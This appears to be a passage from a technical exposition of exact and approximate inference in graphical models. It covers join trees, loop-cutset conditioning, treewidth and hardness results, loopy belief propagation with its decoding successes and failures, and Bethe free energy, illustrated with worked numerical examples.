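Message passing doesn't need arrows. In a Markov field, no link has a parent end and a child end, so one kind of message replaces Pearl's two. Let ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ) be the weight that a link gives to a pair of values, and let φ(xᵢ) be the likelihoods from any evidence about xᵢ alone, or all ones if there is none. The message from i to its neighbour j is

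m(xⱼ) = Σ φ(xᵢ) × ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ) × the product of the messages to i from its other neighbours

where the sum runs over the values of xᵢ. The belief at a node is its own φ times all the incoming messages, rescaled to sum to one. This is the sum-product rule. As in Pearl's scheme, each message leaves out whatever came from its receiver.

Take three variables x₁, x₂ and x₃, each with the values + and −. Links join x₁ to x₂ and x₁ to x₃, and each link gives weight 3 to equal values and 1 to unequal ones, like the fences round the pond. Some evidence favours + for x₁ by 3 to 1. The message from x₂ to x₁ is (3 + 1, 1 + 3) = (4, 4), and x₃ sends the same. Both are flat, so P(x₁ = +) is 3/4 = 0.75. The message from x₁ to x₂ combines the evidence, the link and the message from x₃:

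3 × 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 × 4 = 40 for +

3 × 1 × 4 + 1 × 3 × 4 = 24 for −

Since x₂ has no evidence of its own, P(x₂ = +) = 40/64 = 0.625, and the same holds for x₃.

The messages from x₂ and x₃ are flat only because the weights are symmetric in + and −. If a link gave weight 3 to a pair of pluses and 1 to every other pair, x₂ would send (4, 2) even without evidence. The rows of a potential needn't sum to one, so a branch without evidence can still affect the rest of a Markov field, whereas an unobserved leaf in a Bayesian network would send only ones.

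### Factor graphs and Pearl's rules

Some tables cover more than two variables, as the alarm's does, and a factor graph can represent these too. It has one node for each variable and one for each table, with a link wherever a table mentions a variable. An example in the *Tutorial on Factor Graph and Belief Propagation* is the function

g(x₁, …, x₅) = f_A(x₁) × f_B(x₂) × f_C(x₁, x₂, x₃) × f_D(x₃, x₄) × f_E(x₃, x₅)

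This would fit Holmes's story with a second neighbour in place of the radio. The first two variables would be the burglary and the earthquake, x₃ the alarm, and the last two the phone calls.

A variable sends each of its tables the product of the messages from its other tables. To compute its message to a variable, a table multiplies its entries by the messages from its other variables and sums those variables out. On a Bayesian network, these two rules produce exactly Pearl's lists. For the alarm A, with parents B and E and a child X, the lists are as follows.

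| Message in the factor graph | Pearl's name |
|---|---|
| from the table P(A given B, E) to B | λ_A(B) |
| from the table P(A given B, E) to A | π(A) |
| from A to its own table | λ(A) |
| from A to the table of its child X | π_X(A) |

The first row, for instance, multiplies P(A | B, E) by λ(A) and by the message from E, then sums over A and E. This is Kim and Pearl's formula for the message to a parent.

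The factor graph of a singly connected network is always a tree. Converting the same network to an undirected graph over its variables can create loops. For example, the conversion adds a link between the burglary and the earthquake, which forms a triangle with the alarm.

### Closing the triangle

A third link of the same kind now joins x₂ to x₃. The full table has eight rows, and each row's weight is the product of the evidence and the links.

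| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Weight with two links | Weight with three links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 27 | 81 |
| + | + | − | 9 | 9 |
| + | − | + | 9 | 9 |
| + | − | − | 3 | 9 |
| − | + | + | 1 | 3 |
| − | + | − | 3 | 3 |
| − | − | + | 3 | 3 |
| − | − | − | 9 | 27 |
| Total | | | 64 | 144 |

With three links, P(x₁ = +) is still 108/144 = 0.75, but P(x₂ = +) rises to 96/144 = 0.667. The evidence about x₁ now reaches x₂ directly and also through x₃. The tree rules no longer apply, because they assume that messages arriving over different links carry separate evidence. Many programs use them anyway and return approximate answers. To get exact answers without the full table, we have to turn the graph into a tree.

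### Merging variables

The simplest way is to treat x₂ and x₃ as one variable with four values. The graph then has two nodes and one link, so the tree rules work again. The merged node sends x₁ the message (36, 36), so x₁ stays at 0.75. In the other direction, the weights for the pair are 84 for two pluses, 12 for each mixed pair and 36 for two minuses. Adding 84 and 12 and dividing by the total of 144 gives 0.667 for x₂.

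Merging variables needs no new theory, and few methods do better on a small loop. However, a group of ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 values, and the table linking two such groups has over a million entries. Pearl thought the method became impractical beyond three or four variables. He also objected that a table over merged variables no longer shows which of them depend on which.

### Join trees

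The groups can be much smaller if they overlap. *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures and Their Application to Expert Systems* (Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, 1988) develops this idea by building a join tree, also called a junction tree or clique tree, whose nodes are overlapping groups of variables. The triangle above needs only one group of three, so a longer loop shows the method better.

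In the example of the four houses round the pond, each link has a table for two next-door neighbours, so the obvious groups are north-east, east-south, south-west and west-north. If we join these in a chain in that order, the north house appears in both end groups but in neither of the middle ones, so the beliefs about the north fence at the two ends could disagree. A join tree must satisfy the running intersection property, which means that a variable in two groups is also in every group on the path between them. No tree made of these four pairs has this property.

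Triangulation solves the problem by adding links until every loop of four or more variables has a link between two variables that aren't neighbors in the loop. Here one link is enough, say between east and west. It gets weight 1 for every pair of values, so it doesn't change the distribution. The graph now consists of two triangles, {north, east, west} and {south, east, west}, which form a join tree with a single link. The triangles share east and west, so the messages between them have one entry for each combination of those two fences' values.

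In general, the groups are the largest sets of variables in which every pair is linked. In the discussion printed with Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper, F. V. Jensen proved that the groups can form a join tree exactly when the graph is triangulated. He also proved that one can find the tree by connecting the groups so that linked groups share as many variables as possible in total.

Every original table then goes into one group that contains all its variables, and two passes of messages follow. Suppose we learn that the south fence is white. The southern group sets its entries for a green south fence to zero. It sums out the south fence and sends the northern group 9 if the east and west fences are both white, 1 if both are green, and 3 for either mixed pair. The northern group multiplies this message into its own weights:

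9 × 9 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 100 for a white north fence

1 × 9 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 9 × 1 = 36 for a green one

The probability that the north fence is white is therefore 100/136, or 0.735.

On the second pass, the northern group sends back a message that leaves out the southern group's contribution. The message is 10 if the east and west fences match and 6 if they don't. In the southern group, the weights become 90 for two white fences, 10 for two green ones and 18 for each mixed pair. They again sum to 136, so the east fence is white with probability 108/136, or 0.794. In a larger join tree, the first pass runs from the outermost groups to any chosen group, and the second runs back out.

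### With and without division

The calculation just given follows *Probability Propagation* (Shafer and Shenoy, 1989). Each group keeps its original table and stores the messages from its neighbours separately. To send a message to one neighbour, it multiplies its table by the messages from all the others and sums out the variables that the neighbour lacks.

Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter instead avoid double counting by having a group divide its table by the message it sends on the first pass. Before anyone has looked at a fence, the southern group's message is 10 if east and west match and 6 if they don't. Its weight for three white fences is 9, and dividing by 10 gives 0.9, the probability that the south fence is white if both its neighbours are. On the second pass, the northern group sends back its full weight of 100 for white fences east and west, and the southern group multiplies this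 by 0.9 to get 90. Shafer and Shenoy's version gets the same 90 from 9 × 10.

Pearl faced the same choice between multiplying the other children's messages and dividing out the child's own. Division leaves an interpretable conditional probability in each group and doesn't require storing old messages. Shafer and Shenoy argue that conditional probabilities are a by-product, and that local computation needs only a joint distribution that factors into small tables. Their version therefore extends easily to belief functions, in which conditionals play little part, and it also works for ranking functions.

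It also makes evidence easier to change, because it keeps the original tables. If one input changes, only one of the two messages on each link needs recomputing, which saves about half the work. For n groups, the scheme takes 3n − 2 steps, with two messages on each of the n − 1 links and one final multiplication in each group. Finding all the marginals takes about three times as much work as finding one.

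A group with many neighbours repeats multiplications, however, because computing each outgoing message means multiplying almost the same incoming ones. *Binary Join Trees for Computing Marginals in the Shenoy-Shafer Architecture* (Shenoy, 1995) adds intermediate groups so that none has more than three neighbours. The processors then combine tables two at a time and can reuse the partial products.

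### A join tree for a Bayesian network

Before triangulating a Bayesian network, the modeller links all the parents of each variable to one another and drops the arrowheads, so that every conditional probability table fits inside a group of mutually linked variables. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter called linking the parents "marrying" them, and the resulting graph is called the moral graph.

Their example is a chest clinic with eight yes-or-no variables. A visit to Asia raises the chance of tuberculosis, and smoking raises the chance of lung cancer and of bronchitis. An X-ray can't distinguish tuberculosis from cancer, so the network has a variable "either" for having at least one of them. "Either" affects both the X-ray and breathlessness, which bronchitis can also cause. The network has a loop because smoking leads to breathlessness by two routes, through cancer and through bronchitis.

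Marrying the parents links tuberculosis to cancer, and "either" to bronchitis. Smoking, cancer, "either" and bronchitis still form a loop, so a link is added between cancer and bronchitis to split it into two triangles. The six resulting groups have at most three variables each and 40 table entries in total, compared with 256 in the full table.

The same groups appear if we delete the variables one by one. To delete a variable, we multiply all the tables that include it and sum the product over its values. Shenoy finds the probability of tuberculosis in the clinic example by deleting the variables in the following order.

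| Variable deleted | Variables in the combined table | Variables left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | "either", X-ray | "either" |
| Asia | Asia, tuberculosis | tuberculosis |
| Smoking | smoking, cancer, bronchitis | cancer, bronchitis |
| Breathlessness | "either", bronchitis, breathlessness | "either", bronchitis |
| Bronchitis | cancer, "either", bronchitis | cancer, "either" |
| Cancer | tuberculosis, cancer, "either" | tuberculosis, "either" |
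| "Either" | tuberculosis, "either" | tuberculosis |

Deleting smoking leaves a table for cancer and bronchitis together, which is why triangulation links them. The order of deletion greatly affects the size of the tables. If we deleted "either" first, the combined table would cover tuberculosis, cancer, bronchitis, the X-ray, breathlessness and "either", and would have 64 entries. A common rule of thumb is to delete next whichever variable gives the smallest combined table. Geneticists had used variable deletion since 1978 under the name of peeling. The join tree also stores the intermediate tables, so we can find the probability of lung cancer without starting again.

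In the 1988 discussion, Gregory Cooper gave an upper limit of 3K + gθ arithmetic operations for updating on each piece of evidence, where K is the total number of table entries, g the number of groups and θ the size of the largest table. For the clinic, the limit is 3 × 40 + 6 × 8 = 168 operations. K. G. Olesen and S. K. Andersen pointed out in the same discussion that one tree can be used for every patient, because it depends on the graph and not on the evidence.

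Pearl suggested there describing the whole method as merging variables into groups and then applying his tree rules, with each group as a compound variable. He also asked whether groups without overlaps might sometimes be better, since the largest in his example would have two variables. For the fences, the groups would be {north}, {east, west} and {south}. This grouping has no advantage, because the table linking the north fence to the east-west pair still covers three variables.

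A join tree can also give joint probabilities, whereas Pearl's rules report one variable at a time. After the neighbour's call, Holmes assigns probability 0.751 to a burglary and 0.075 to an earthquake. The probability that both happened is 0.0008, not the 0.056 he would get by multiplying these, because either cause alone is enough to explain the call. A group containing both causes and the alarm gives the correct figure directly. *Evidence Absorption and Propagation through Evidence Reversals* (Shachter, 2013) compares the two methods with a third, which applies Bayes' rule by reversing arrows in the graph. All three do the same calculation when no variable has more than one parent. When a variable has several parents, Pearl's method keeps the graph but tracks only the marginals, while the other two change the graph to keep the joint distribution.

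### Conditioning on variables that cut the loops

The remaining method is reasoning by cases. Suppose we know x₁ in the triangle. Its links then only pass fixed evidence to x₂ and x₃, and the one remaining link, between x₂ and x₃, forms a tree. The tree rules give P(x₂ = +) = 0.833 if x₁ is + and 0.167 if x₁ is −. These cases have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, so the weighted average is P(x₂ = +) = 0.667.

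In general, if C stands for the variables that cut the loops and E for the evidence,

P(x | E) = Σ P(x | E, c) × P(c | E)

where the sum runs over every combination of values c. The tree rules supply both factors. The second is proportional to the probability of c together with the evidence, which is the sum before scaling in each case.

Choosing the cut takes more care in directed graphs. Earthquakes might lead to looting, which would add an arrow from earthquake to burglary and close a loop with the alarm. If we applied the polytree rules unchanged, the alarm's processor would multiply the overall probability of a burglary by the probability of no earthquake, although part of the burglary probability comes from looting after an earthquake. Suermondt and Cooper (1990), in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, trace the errors to such products,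 in which the same variable is true in one factor and false in another.

The remedy is to fix at least one variable in every loop, choosing one with at most one parent in that loop. Fixing either the earthquake or the burglary would work, but fixing the alarm wouldn't, because it is a common effect, and knowing a common effect opens the path between its causes.

Suppose looters raise the probability of a burglary from 0.01 to 0.1 if there is an earthquake. Holmes has received the call and heard the report. We first assume that there was an earthquake, then that there wasn't.

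| | Earthquake | No earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this case and all the evidence | 0.000736 | 0.000001 |
| Weight after scaling | 0.9986 | 0.0014 |
| Probability of a burglary in this case | 0.109 | 0.812 |

With looting, the radio report lowers the probability of a burglary only to the weighted average, 0.110. Without looting, the report lowered it from 0.751 to 0.0121, which would have justified staying at work.

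Conditioning needs little memory, since a program can work through the cases one at a time on the original graph. Pearl also found it natural, because people often settle a hard question by assuming first one thing and then the opposite. But each variable added to the cut multiplies the number of cases, and Suermondt and Cooper note that ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024. They prove that finding the smallest cut is NP-hard, and offer a quick procedure that finds a small one.

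Join trees handle many separate loops better than conditioning does. If ten ponds with four houses each are joined in a row by single links, conditioning has to cut every loop, which takes ten variables and 1,024 cases, but the join tree never needs a group larger than three. Conditioning is never much faster than a join tree. If a few variables cut all the loops, we can add them to every group in a join tree for the rest of the graph, and the largest group grows by no more than the size of the cut. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether the time a join tree saves is worth the memory its tables take up.

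### Treewidth

A graph's treewidth is one less than the number of variables in the largest group of its best join tree, the one whose largest group is as small as possible. An undirected tree has treewidth 1, and a ring has treewidth 2 whether it has four houses or a thousand. For a Bayesian network, we measure the treewidth of the moral graph. With n yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, the best join tree needs at most n groups, each with a table of at most 2^(w+1) entries. The amount of computation therefore grows linearly with the number of variables but exponentially with the treewidth.

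A square grid with m variables on each side has treewidth m, so the largest table grows quickly with m. It has about 2,000 entries when m is 10 and about 2 billion when m is 30, even though the larger grid has only 900 variables and none has more than four neighbours.

Finding the best join tree is NP-hard, so programs rely on rules of thumb. Augustine Kong, another contributor to the 1988 discussion, warned against simply adding as few links as possible when triangulating. A graph with few added links can still have one huge group, and the largest table accounts for most of the computation.

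Exact updating is feasible for some medical networks but not others. MUNIN, a system for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, had 25 variables for a single muscle in 1988, and no group had more than four. The full version, which researchers now use as a benchmark, has 1,041 variables, and join-tree programs update it exactly. QMR, a system for internal medicine, had almost 600 diseases and 4,000 symptoms and other findings in 1988. As Max Henrion pointed out in the discussion, some findings had as many as 150 possible causes. Marrying the parents of such a finding would give a group of 151 variables and a table with 2¹⁵¹ entries. MUNIN avoided this partly by treating its diseases as a single variable with 11 values, which assumes that a patient has only one of them.

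### Proofs of hardness

Cooper proved that exact updating is NP-hard, so a better method is unlikely to remove the difficulty in general. His proof translates a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether conditions such as "p or q or not r" can all hold under one assignment of true and false to the letters. No known method solves every such puzzle efficiently.

Each letter becomes a root variable with probability 0.5 of being true. Each condition becomes a child of its three letters, with a table of zeros and ones that makes it true exactly when the letters satisfy it. A chain of variables then checks the conditions in turn, and the last variable is "yes" only if all of them hold. The tables are tiny, so the network takes little space. The probability of a final "yes" is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could always compute this probability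 quickly could solve every puzzle quickly.

The exact probability also gives the number of solutions, once it is multiplied by the number of equally likely assignments (1,048,576 for 20 letters). Exact updating is therefore #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems that computer scientists believe are even harder than finding one solution.

Approximation can be just as hard. An estimate guaranteed to be within, say, a factor of two would still tell us whether the probability is zero. Without evidence, we can easily guarantee a small absolute error by tossing coins for the letters thousands of times and counting how often the final variable is "yes". Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that this guarantee is hard to give with evidence. Suppose a program could estimate any conditional probability with an error below 0.5. We tell it that the final variable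 is "yes" and ask for the probability of p. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true value is above zero, so some solution makes p true. Otherwise the true value is below one, so some solution makes p false. We fix p accordingly and do the same for each remaining letter, which gives us a solution if there is one.

These guarantees have to cover the worst case, including tables full of zeros and ones. Some networks without such extreme probabilities allow a guaranteed approximation in reasonable time, even though exact updating would take too long. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a post by Princeton's LIPS research group, adds that drawing samples from a distribution can be easy even when calculating its probabilities is not.

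*Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, a page from the French national research centre CNRS, lists exact updating as NP-hard even for singly connected networks, citing a 2005 paper by Wu and Butz. This is compatible with Pearl's result because the two measure a network's size differently. Pearl's rules take time in proportion to the size of the tables, and a network with few variables can still have large tables if some variables have many parents.

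In 2010, Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag largely ruled out the possibility that some other feature of a graph could make updating easy for all tables when the treewidth is large. They assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the logic puzzles above take exponential time in the worst case. On this assumption, any method that works for all tables on graphs of large treewidth must take time that grows almost as fast as the network's size raised to the power of its treewidth. More precisely, the exponent can't grow more slowly than the treewidth divided by its logarithm.

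Special probability tables can still make exact updating easy in a graph with many loops. Under a noisy-OR gate, a symptom that is definitely absent leaves its possible causes independent. A doctor who rules out a symptom with 150 possible causes can therefore update each disease separately, without using the full table of 2¹⁵¹ entries.

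## Letting messages circulate in a graph with loops

When a graph's treewidth is large, neither join trees nor conditioning can update it in reasonable time. An alternative, called loopy propagation, is to ignore the loops. Every node applies the rules for trees, and the rounds of messages continue until the numbers stop changing. Each round takes only one message in each direction on every link, however complex the graph.

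Pearl warned in 1986 that messages in a graph with loops might circulate indefinitely and that the process would not reach the correct beliefs. In a passage that Murphy and colleagues quote from his 1988 book, he added that probabilistic networks normally do settle, but not on the correct probabilities.

### How a variable's own evidence returns

The three-variable field with its third link is a small example of this. Each link gives weight 3 to equal values and 1 to unequal ones, and the evidence favours + for x₁ by 3 to 1. All messages start at (1, 1), and in each round every node sends new messages to both its neighbours at once.

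| Round | P(x₁ = +) | P(x₂ = +) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.682 |
| 3 | 0.794 | 0.682 |
| 6 | 0.798 | 0.697 |
| Settled | 0.798 | 0.699 |
| Exact | 0.750 | 0.667 |

The belief in x₁ is correct for two rounds. In round 1, x₁ sends its evidence to x₂, and the link weakens the odds from 3:1 to 5:3. In round 2, x₂ passes this on to x₃ as 9:7, and in round 3, x₃ passes it to x₁ as 17:15. The same evidence also reaches x₁ by the opposite route. The processor for x₁ multiplies 3 by 17/15 twice, as if both messages were new evidence, which gives odds of 3.85:1. Each node followed the rule of leaving out whatever came from the receiver. But x₃ can leave out only what x₁ sent it directly, because the message from x₂ doesn't show that its evidence also came from x₁.

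Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, describes the process with an "unwrapped" tree, which has a new copy of a variable each time a message passes through it. After three rounds, the belief in x₁ is the exact answer for the middle variable of the chain

x₁ – x₂ – x₃ – x₁ – x₂ – x₃ – x₁

in which every copy of x₁ has its own 3-to-1 evidence. Each further round adds a variable at both ends. The messages settle when the ends are so far away that they no longer affect the middle. Loopy propagation therefore gives exact answers to a different problem, and its success depends on how closely that problem resembles the original.

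For a single loop, Weiss worked out the difference. One trip round the loop multiplies a message by a fixed matrix, which in this example has eigenvalues of 132.4 and 11.6. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) They sum to 144, the total weight in the full table. The correct probability is a weighted average of the settled belief and its opposite:

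(132.4 × 0.798 + 11.6 × 0.202) / 144 = 0.750

A node can find the ratio of the two eigenvalues, 0.088, from its own messages, because each trip round the loop eventually changes them by 0.088 times as much as the trip before. Errors are therefore small when messages settle quickly, and on a single loop of two-valued variables each node can use this ratio to correct its own belief. The correction moves a belief of 0.798 to 0.750, but one version of the formula in Weiss's paper has a plus sign where a minus belongs and would give 0.846.

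Weiss also proved that the uncorrected belief in any two-valued variable on a single loop is on the same side of 0.5 as the exact probability. This guarantee doesn't cover variables attached to the loop but not on it, because their own evidence counts once while the loop's evidence counts several times.

### Beliefs that are too cautious

Double counting can make beliefs too moderate as well as too extreme. Suppose all three links favoured unequal values by 3 to 1. The evidence about x₁ would reverse on every link, so after three links it would return as evidence against the value it first supported. The exact probability would still be 0.75, but the messages would settle at 0.705.

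The same thing happens in the Holmes network where looting after earthquakes closes a loop. Before the neighbour's call, the alarm's messages to its causes are flat, so nothing circulates. After the call, the tree rules converge to a burglary probability of 0.649 instead of the correct 0.758. After the radio report, they give 0.117 instead of 0.110.

*Decisiveness in Loopy Propagation* (Bolt and van der Gaag, 2006) explains the direction of such errors for simple loops of two-valued variables. It compares the direct influence between two causes with the influence that evidence about their common effect creates between them. Circulating evidence makes the beliefs too extreme if the two influences have the same sign and too cautious if the signs differ. An earthquake makes a burglary more likely through looting but less likely by explaining away the call, so Holmes's beliefs are too close to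 0.5.

The direction of the error can depend on what is observed. In one of Bolt and van der Gaag's examples, when a variable is observed to be "yes", message passing gives a probability of 0.170 instead of the exact 0.091, which is too cautious. When the variable is observed to be "no", it gives 0.283 instead of 0.360, which is too extreme.

### Success in decoding

Loopy propagation became well known for its use in decoding error-correcting codes. A sender protects a string of bits by also transmitting extra bits computed from it. The receiver gets a noisy version of all the bits and must compute the probability that each original bit was a 1.

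In the low-density parity-check codes that Robert Gallager published in the early 1960s, each check requires a small group of bits to contain an even number of ones. Suppose a check covers three bits, and evidence from outside the check gives two of them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of being 1. The third bit must be 1 if exactly one of the others is. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The check sends this number to the third bit, which combines it with its own noisy reading and the messages from its other checks. Since each bit belongs to several checks, the graph has many loops.

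Turbo codes, which Claude Berrou and two colleagues introduced in 1993, encode the same bits twice, the second time in a shuffled order. The receiver has one decoder for each encoding. The decoders take turns, and each sends the other its probabilities for the bits after removing the other's contribution.

McEliece, MacKay and Cheng (1998), in *Turbo Decoding as an Instance of Pearl's "Belief Propagation" Algorithm*, proved that turbo decoding is Pearl's algorithm applied to a network in which every bit is a parent of both encodings. Any two bits then form a loop with the two encodings. A join tree is infeasible because the moral graph of the original turbo code has a group of 16,384 mutually linked variables. Frey and MacKay (1997), in *A Revolution*, had already reported that the two best decoders then known both propagated probabilities in networks with cycles.

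Turbo codes came close to the theoretical limit on reliable communication over a noisy channel, but nobody could fully explain why their decoder worked so well. McEliece and colleagues suspected that undiscovered theorems would show that propagation "converges with high probability to a near-optimum value" on a broad class of graphs with loops. They thought the shuffling in turbo codes made the code itself good and had nothing directly to do with the decoder's accuracy. They also knew of cases in which the decoder never settled. Engineers usually stop it after a fixed number of rounds.

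A decoder's task is also easier than Holmes's in that it only has to decide whether each bit is more likely to be 0 or 1. For that purpose, a belief of 0.8 is as good as the correct 0.75. Holmes needs an accurate probability because he has to weigh the inconvenience of driving home against the risk of a burglary.

### Tests on other networks

To test whether the success was limited to codes, Murphy and colleagues ran loopy propagation on four kinds of network and compared the resulting beliefs with exact ones.

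| Network | Description | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PYRAMID | layers of two-valued variables with random tables, a structure common in image analysis | always settled, after 10.2 rounds on average |
| toyQMR | small random networks of diseases and symptoms, with noisy-OR gates | always settled, after 8.65 rounds on average |
| ALARM | a network that medical experts built for monitoring intensive-care patients | always settled, after 14.55 rounds on average |
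| QMR-DT | a version of QMR, the very large network for internal medicine | settled in none of four cases |

In the first three networks, the settled beliefs agreed closely with the exact ones. Murphy and colleagues also tried likelihood weighting, which estimates probabilities from random samples. With 200 samples, its estimates for ALARM correlated rather weakly with the exact values, but they improved considerably with 1,000.

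In QMR-DT, the probabilities of nearly all the diseases flipped between two quite different values. The correct value wasn't always between them, and averaging them gave very poor results. All four cases had fewer than 20 positive findings, because the exact method available for comparison takes time exponential in the number of positive findings.

QMR-DT oscillated because of its low prior probabilities, not its size. The prior probability of a disease in QMR-DT is typically about one in a thousand, while the priors in toyQMR were random numbers between 0 and 1. Murphy and colleagues found that toyQMR also oscillated with low priors. They also tried random priors in QMR-DT, and it settled in all four cases, with beliefs close to the exact ones. Weak links between diseases and symptoms could also cause oscillation.

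Low priors and weak links both make positive findings rare, so Murphy and colleagues guessed that the messages failed to settle because the evidence was improbable under the model. They tested this by giving PYRAMID very untypical evidence. The messages still settled in 98 of 100 runs, and in all 100 with a slightly looser definition of settling, so they concluded that there must be another explanation.

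### What the messages are minimising

Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2000) showed in *Generalized Belief Propagation* that if the messages settle, the answers they give correspond to a stationary point of the Bethe free energy, a quantity from statistical physics. This holds for any number of loops.

To define it, we start with the exact version. Let W(x) be the weight of a combination of values x, and let Z be the sum of all the weights. The free energy of a trial distribution b is

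F(b) = −Σ b(x) × ln W(x) + Σ b(x) × ln b(x)

The first term is low when b gives high probability to combinations with large weights. The second is minus the entropy of b, so it is low when b spreads probability widely. F(b) equals the relative entropy between b and the true distribution, minus ln Z. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so F is lowest at the true distribution. However, b has an entry for every combination, so minimising F is no easier than using the full table.

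The Bethe version keeps only a table bᵢ for each variable and a table bᵢⱼ for each link. These are enough to compute the first term exactly, because W is a product of weights for single variables and links. The entropy H needs an approximation:

H ≈ Σ H(bᵢⱼ) − Σ (dᵢ − 1) × H(bᵢ)

The first sum runs over the links and the second over the variables, and dᵢ is the number of links at variable i. Each variable appears in the link tables once per link, so the second sum subtracts the repeats.

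On a tree this formula is exact, because the joint distribution is the product of the link tables divided by each variable's table raised to the power dᵢ − 1. For the chain x₂ – x₁ – x₃, it is P(x₁, x₂) × P(x₁, x₃) / P(x₁). On a triangle the formula can fail badly. Three fair coins that always match have a joint entropy of one bit, but the formula gives zero, because it subtracts three bits for the coins from three bits for the links.

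The tables must also agree with one another, so that summing x₂ out of the table for x₁ and x₂ gives the table for x₁. In *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms* (2004), Yedidia and colleagues show that the stationary points under these constraints are exactly the points where the message rules leave every message unchanged. In the triangle, the true minimum is −ln 144, or −4.970, while the settled messages give −ln 132.4, or −4.886. The loop contributes the missing weight of 11.6.

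Because the constraints are only local, the tables may agree wherever they overlap and still not fit any joint distribution. Suppose three voters are linked in a triangle, and each link gives weight 4 to disagreement and 1 to agreement. With no other evidence, all messages stay flat, and each voter correctly gets a probability of 0.5 of voting yes. But in the link tables, each pair disagrees with probability 0.8, the same impossible figure the expert gave for three voters. The exact probability is 64/98, or 0.653.

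### Settling, and settling in the wrong place

A simple condition guarantees that the messages settle. Suppose all variables have two values, and each link gives weight w to equal values and 1 to unequal ones, with w greater than 1. If the log odds entering a link change by some amount, the log odds leaving it change by at most (w − 1)/(w + 1) times that amount. A node with d links adds up the log odds from d − 1 neighbours before it writes to the remaining one. Differences between two sets of messages therefore shrink in every round if, at every node,

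(d − 1) × (w − 1)/(w + 1) < 1

The messages then reach the same final values from any starting point. In the triangle, d is 2 and w is 3, so the left side is 0.5. Any single ring meets the condition, however strong its links, as long as no combination has weight zero. But the final values can still give wrong beliefs, as they do in the triangle.

Mooij and Kappen's *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm* gives broader conditions that cover tables with more than two variables and, under some further assumptions, tables with zeros. For two-valued variables, the conditions also account for the evidence at each node and whether links favour equal or unequal values. A program can check the conditions in time polynomial in the number of variables. Messages may still settle in a graph that fails such a test, and *Message Error Analysis of Loopy Belief Propagation for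 the Sum-Product Algorithm* (2010) notes that the necessary conditions were unknown at the time. But for links that all favour equal values, Mooij's *Sufficient conditions for convergence of Loopy Belief Propagation* (2012) reports conditions that seem to be sharp, meaning they could not be any looser.

The houses round the pond show what can happen beyond the limit. Suppose each household now also wants to match the house opposite, so all six pairs are linked. Each link gives weight 4 to matching fences, so the left side of the condition is 2 × 3/5 = 1.2. If every message favours white by r to 1, the next round's messages favour it by (4r² + 1)/(r² + 4) to 1. Three values of r stay the same from one round to the next: 1, 2.618 and 0.382. The calculated probability that a house has a white fence is then 0.5, 0.947 and 0.053 respectively.

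The correct answer is 0.5, since nothing in the model favours either colour. Uniform starting messages keep the beliefs at 0.5, but if all of them favour white even slightly, the beliefs move to 0.947. Of the three fixed points, only the two wrong ones are stable.

If the households instead want their fences to differ, with the same strength, the messages can oscillate. When all the messages favour white, every household concludes that its fence should be green, and in the next round the reverse happens. The beliefs end up alternating between 0.947 and 0.053.

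A common remedy is damping, in which each node uses a weighted average of the new message and the previous one. With equal weights, the flipping fences go straight to 0.5. Damping doesn't move the fixed points, because the new and previous messages are identical there and averaging them changes nothing.

Even if damping makes the messages settle, the fixed point they reach may give inaccurate beliefs. When Murphy and colleagues damped the messages by giving the old message a weight of 0.1, three of the four QMR-DT cases settled, but in several cases some of the beliefs were quite inaccurate. In their other experiments, the beliefs were good in networks that settled without damping, so I would trust a network less if it needed damping to settle.

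### Passing messages between larger groups

Yedidia and colleagues' free energy also suggests how to improve the answers. In generalised belief propagation, overlapping groups of variables called regions exchange messages, and the entropy formula corrects for the overlaps. On a three-by-three grid of variables, the regions might be the four two-by-two squares. The formula adds the squares' entropies and subtracts those of the four inner links, each of which lies in two squares. The centre variable lies in all four squares and all four links, so its count cancels to zero and the formula adds its entropy once more.

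This handles the short loops inside each square exactly and approximates only the longer ones. Yedidia and colleagues found that it can be much more accurate than ordinary propagation. The computation grows exponentially with the size of the regions, and they left open how best to choose them.

In *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs*, Yang, Wang and Lan (2026) use a program to choose the groups. For each node, the program finds paths of up to r steps that connect two of the node's neighbours without passing through the node, and adds everything on those paths to the node's neighbourhood. In the factor graph of the triangle, a four-step path through x₂ and x₃ joins the two link tables next to x₁, so r = 4 includes the whole loop. They prove that if the neighbourhoods capture all the dependence that loops create, the messages converge to the exact marginals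 in finitely many rounds. With smaller neighbourhoods, the answers are approximate.

Their method also works for Gaussian variables, whose distributions are bell curves. Ordinary propagation often gets the variances of these variables wrong in a graph with loops, even when it settles. In the exact case, the new method gets both means and variances right. Yang and colleagues tested it on models of power grids, where it was generally more accurate with larger neighbourhoods and was exact for several systems.

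Engineers often assume that messages are Gaussian even when their measurements are not. *Belief Propagation Converges to Gaussian Distributions in Sparsely-Connected Factor Graphs* (Yates, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that beliefs approach a Gaussian as the distance from the nearest measurement grows. Each link adds an independent error to the message, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many such errors is nearly Gaussian. The same argument applies to a graph with loops once it is unwrapped into a tree.

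The proof assumes that every table has finite moments and covers at most two variables, that no single table dominates the uncertainty along a path, and that each link depends only on the difference between its two variables. Where paths branch or form loops, the messages must already be nearly Gaussian. A precise local measurement can also keep a belief from becoming Gaussian. The theorem concerns only the shape of the beliefs, so even a perfectly Gaussian belief may be too narrow because of double counting.

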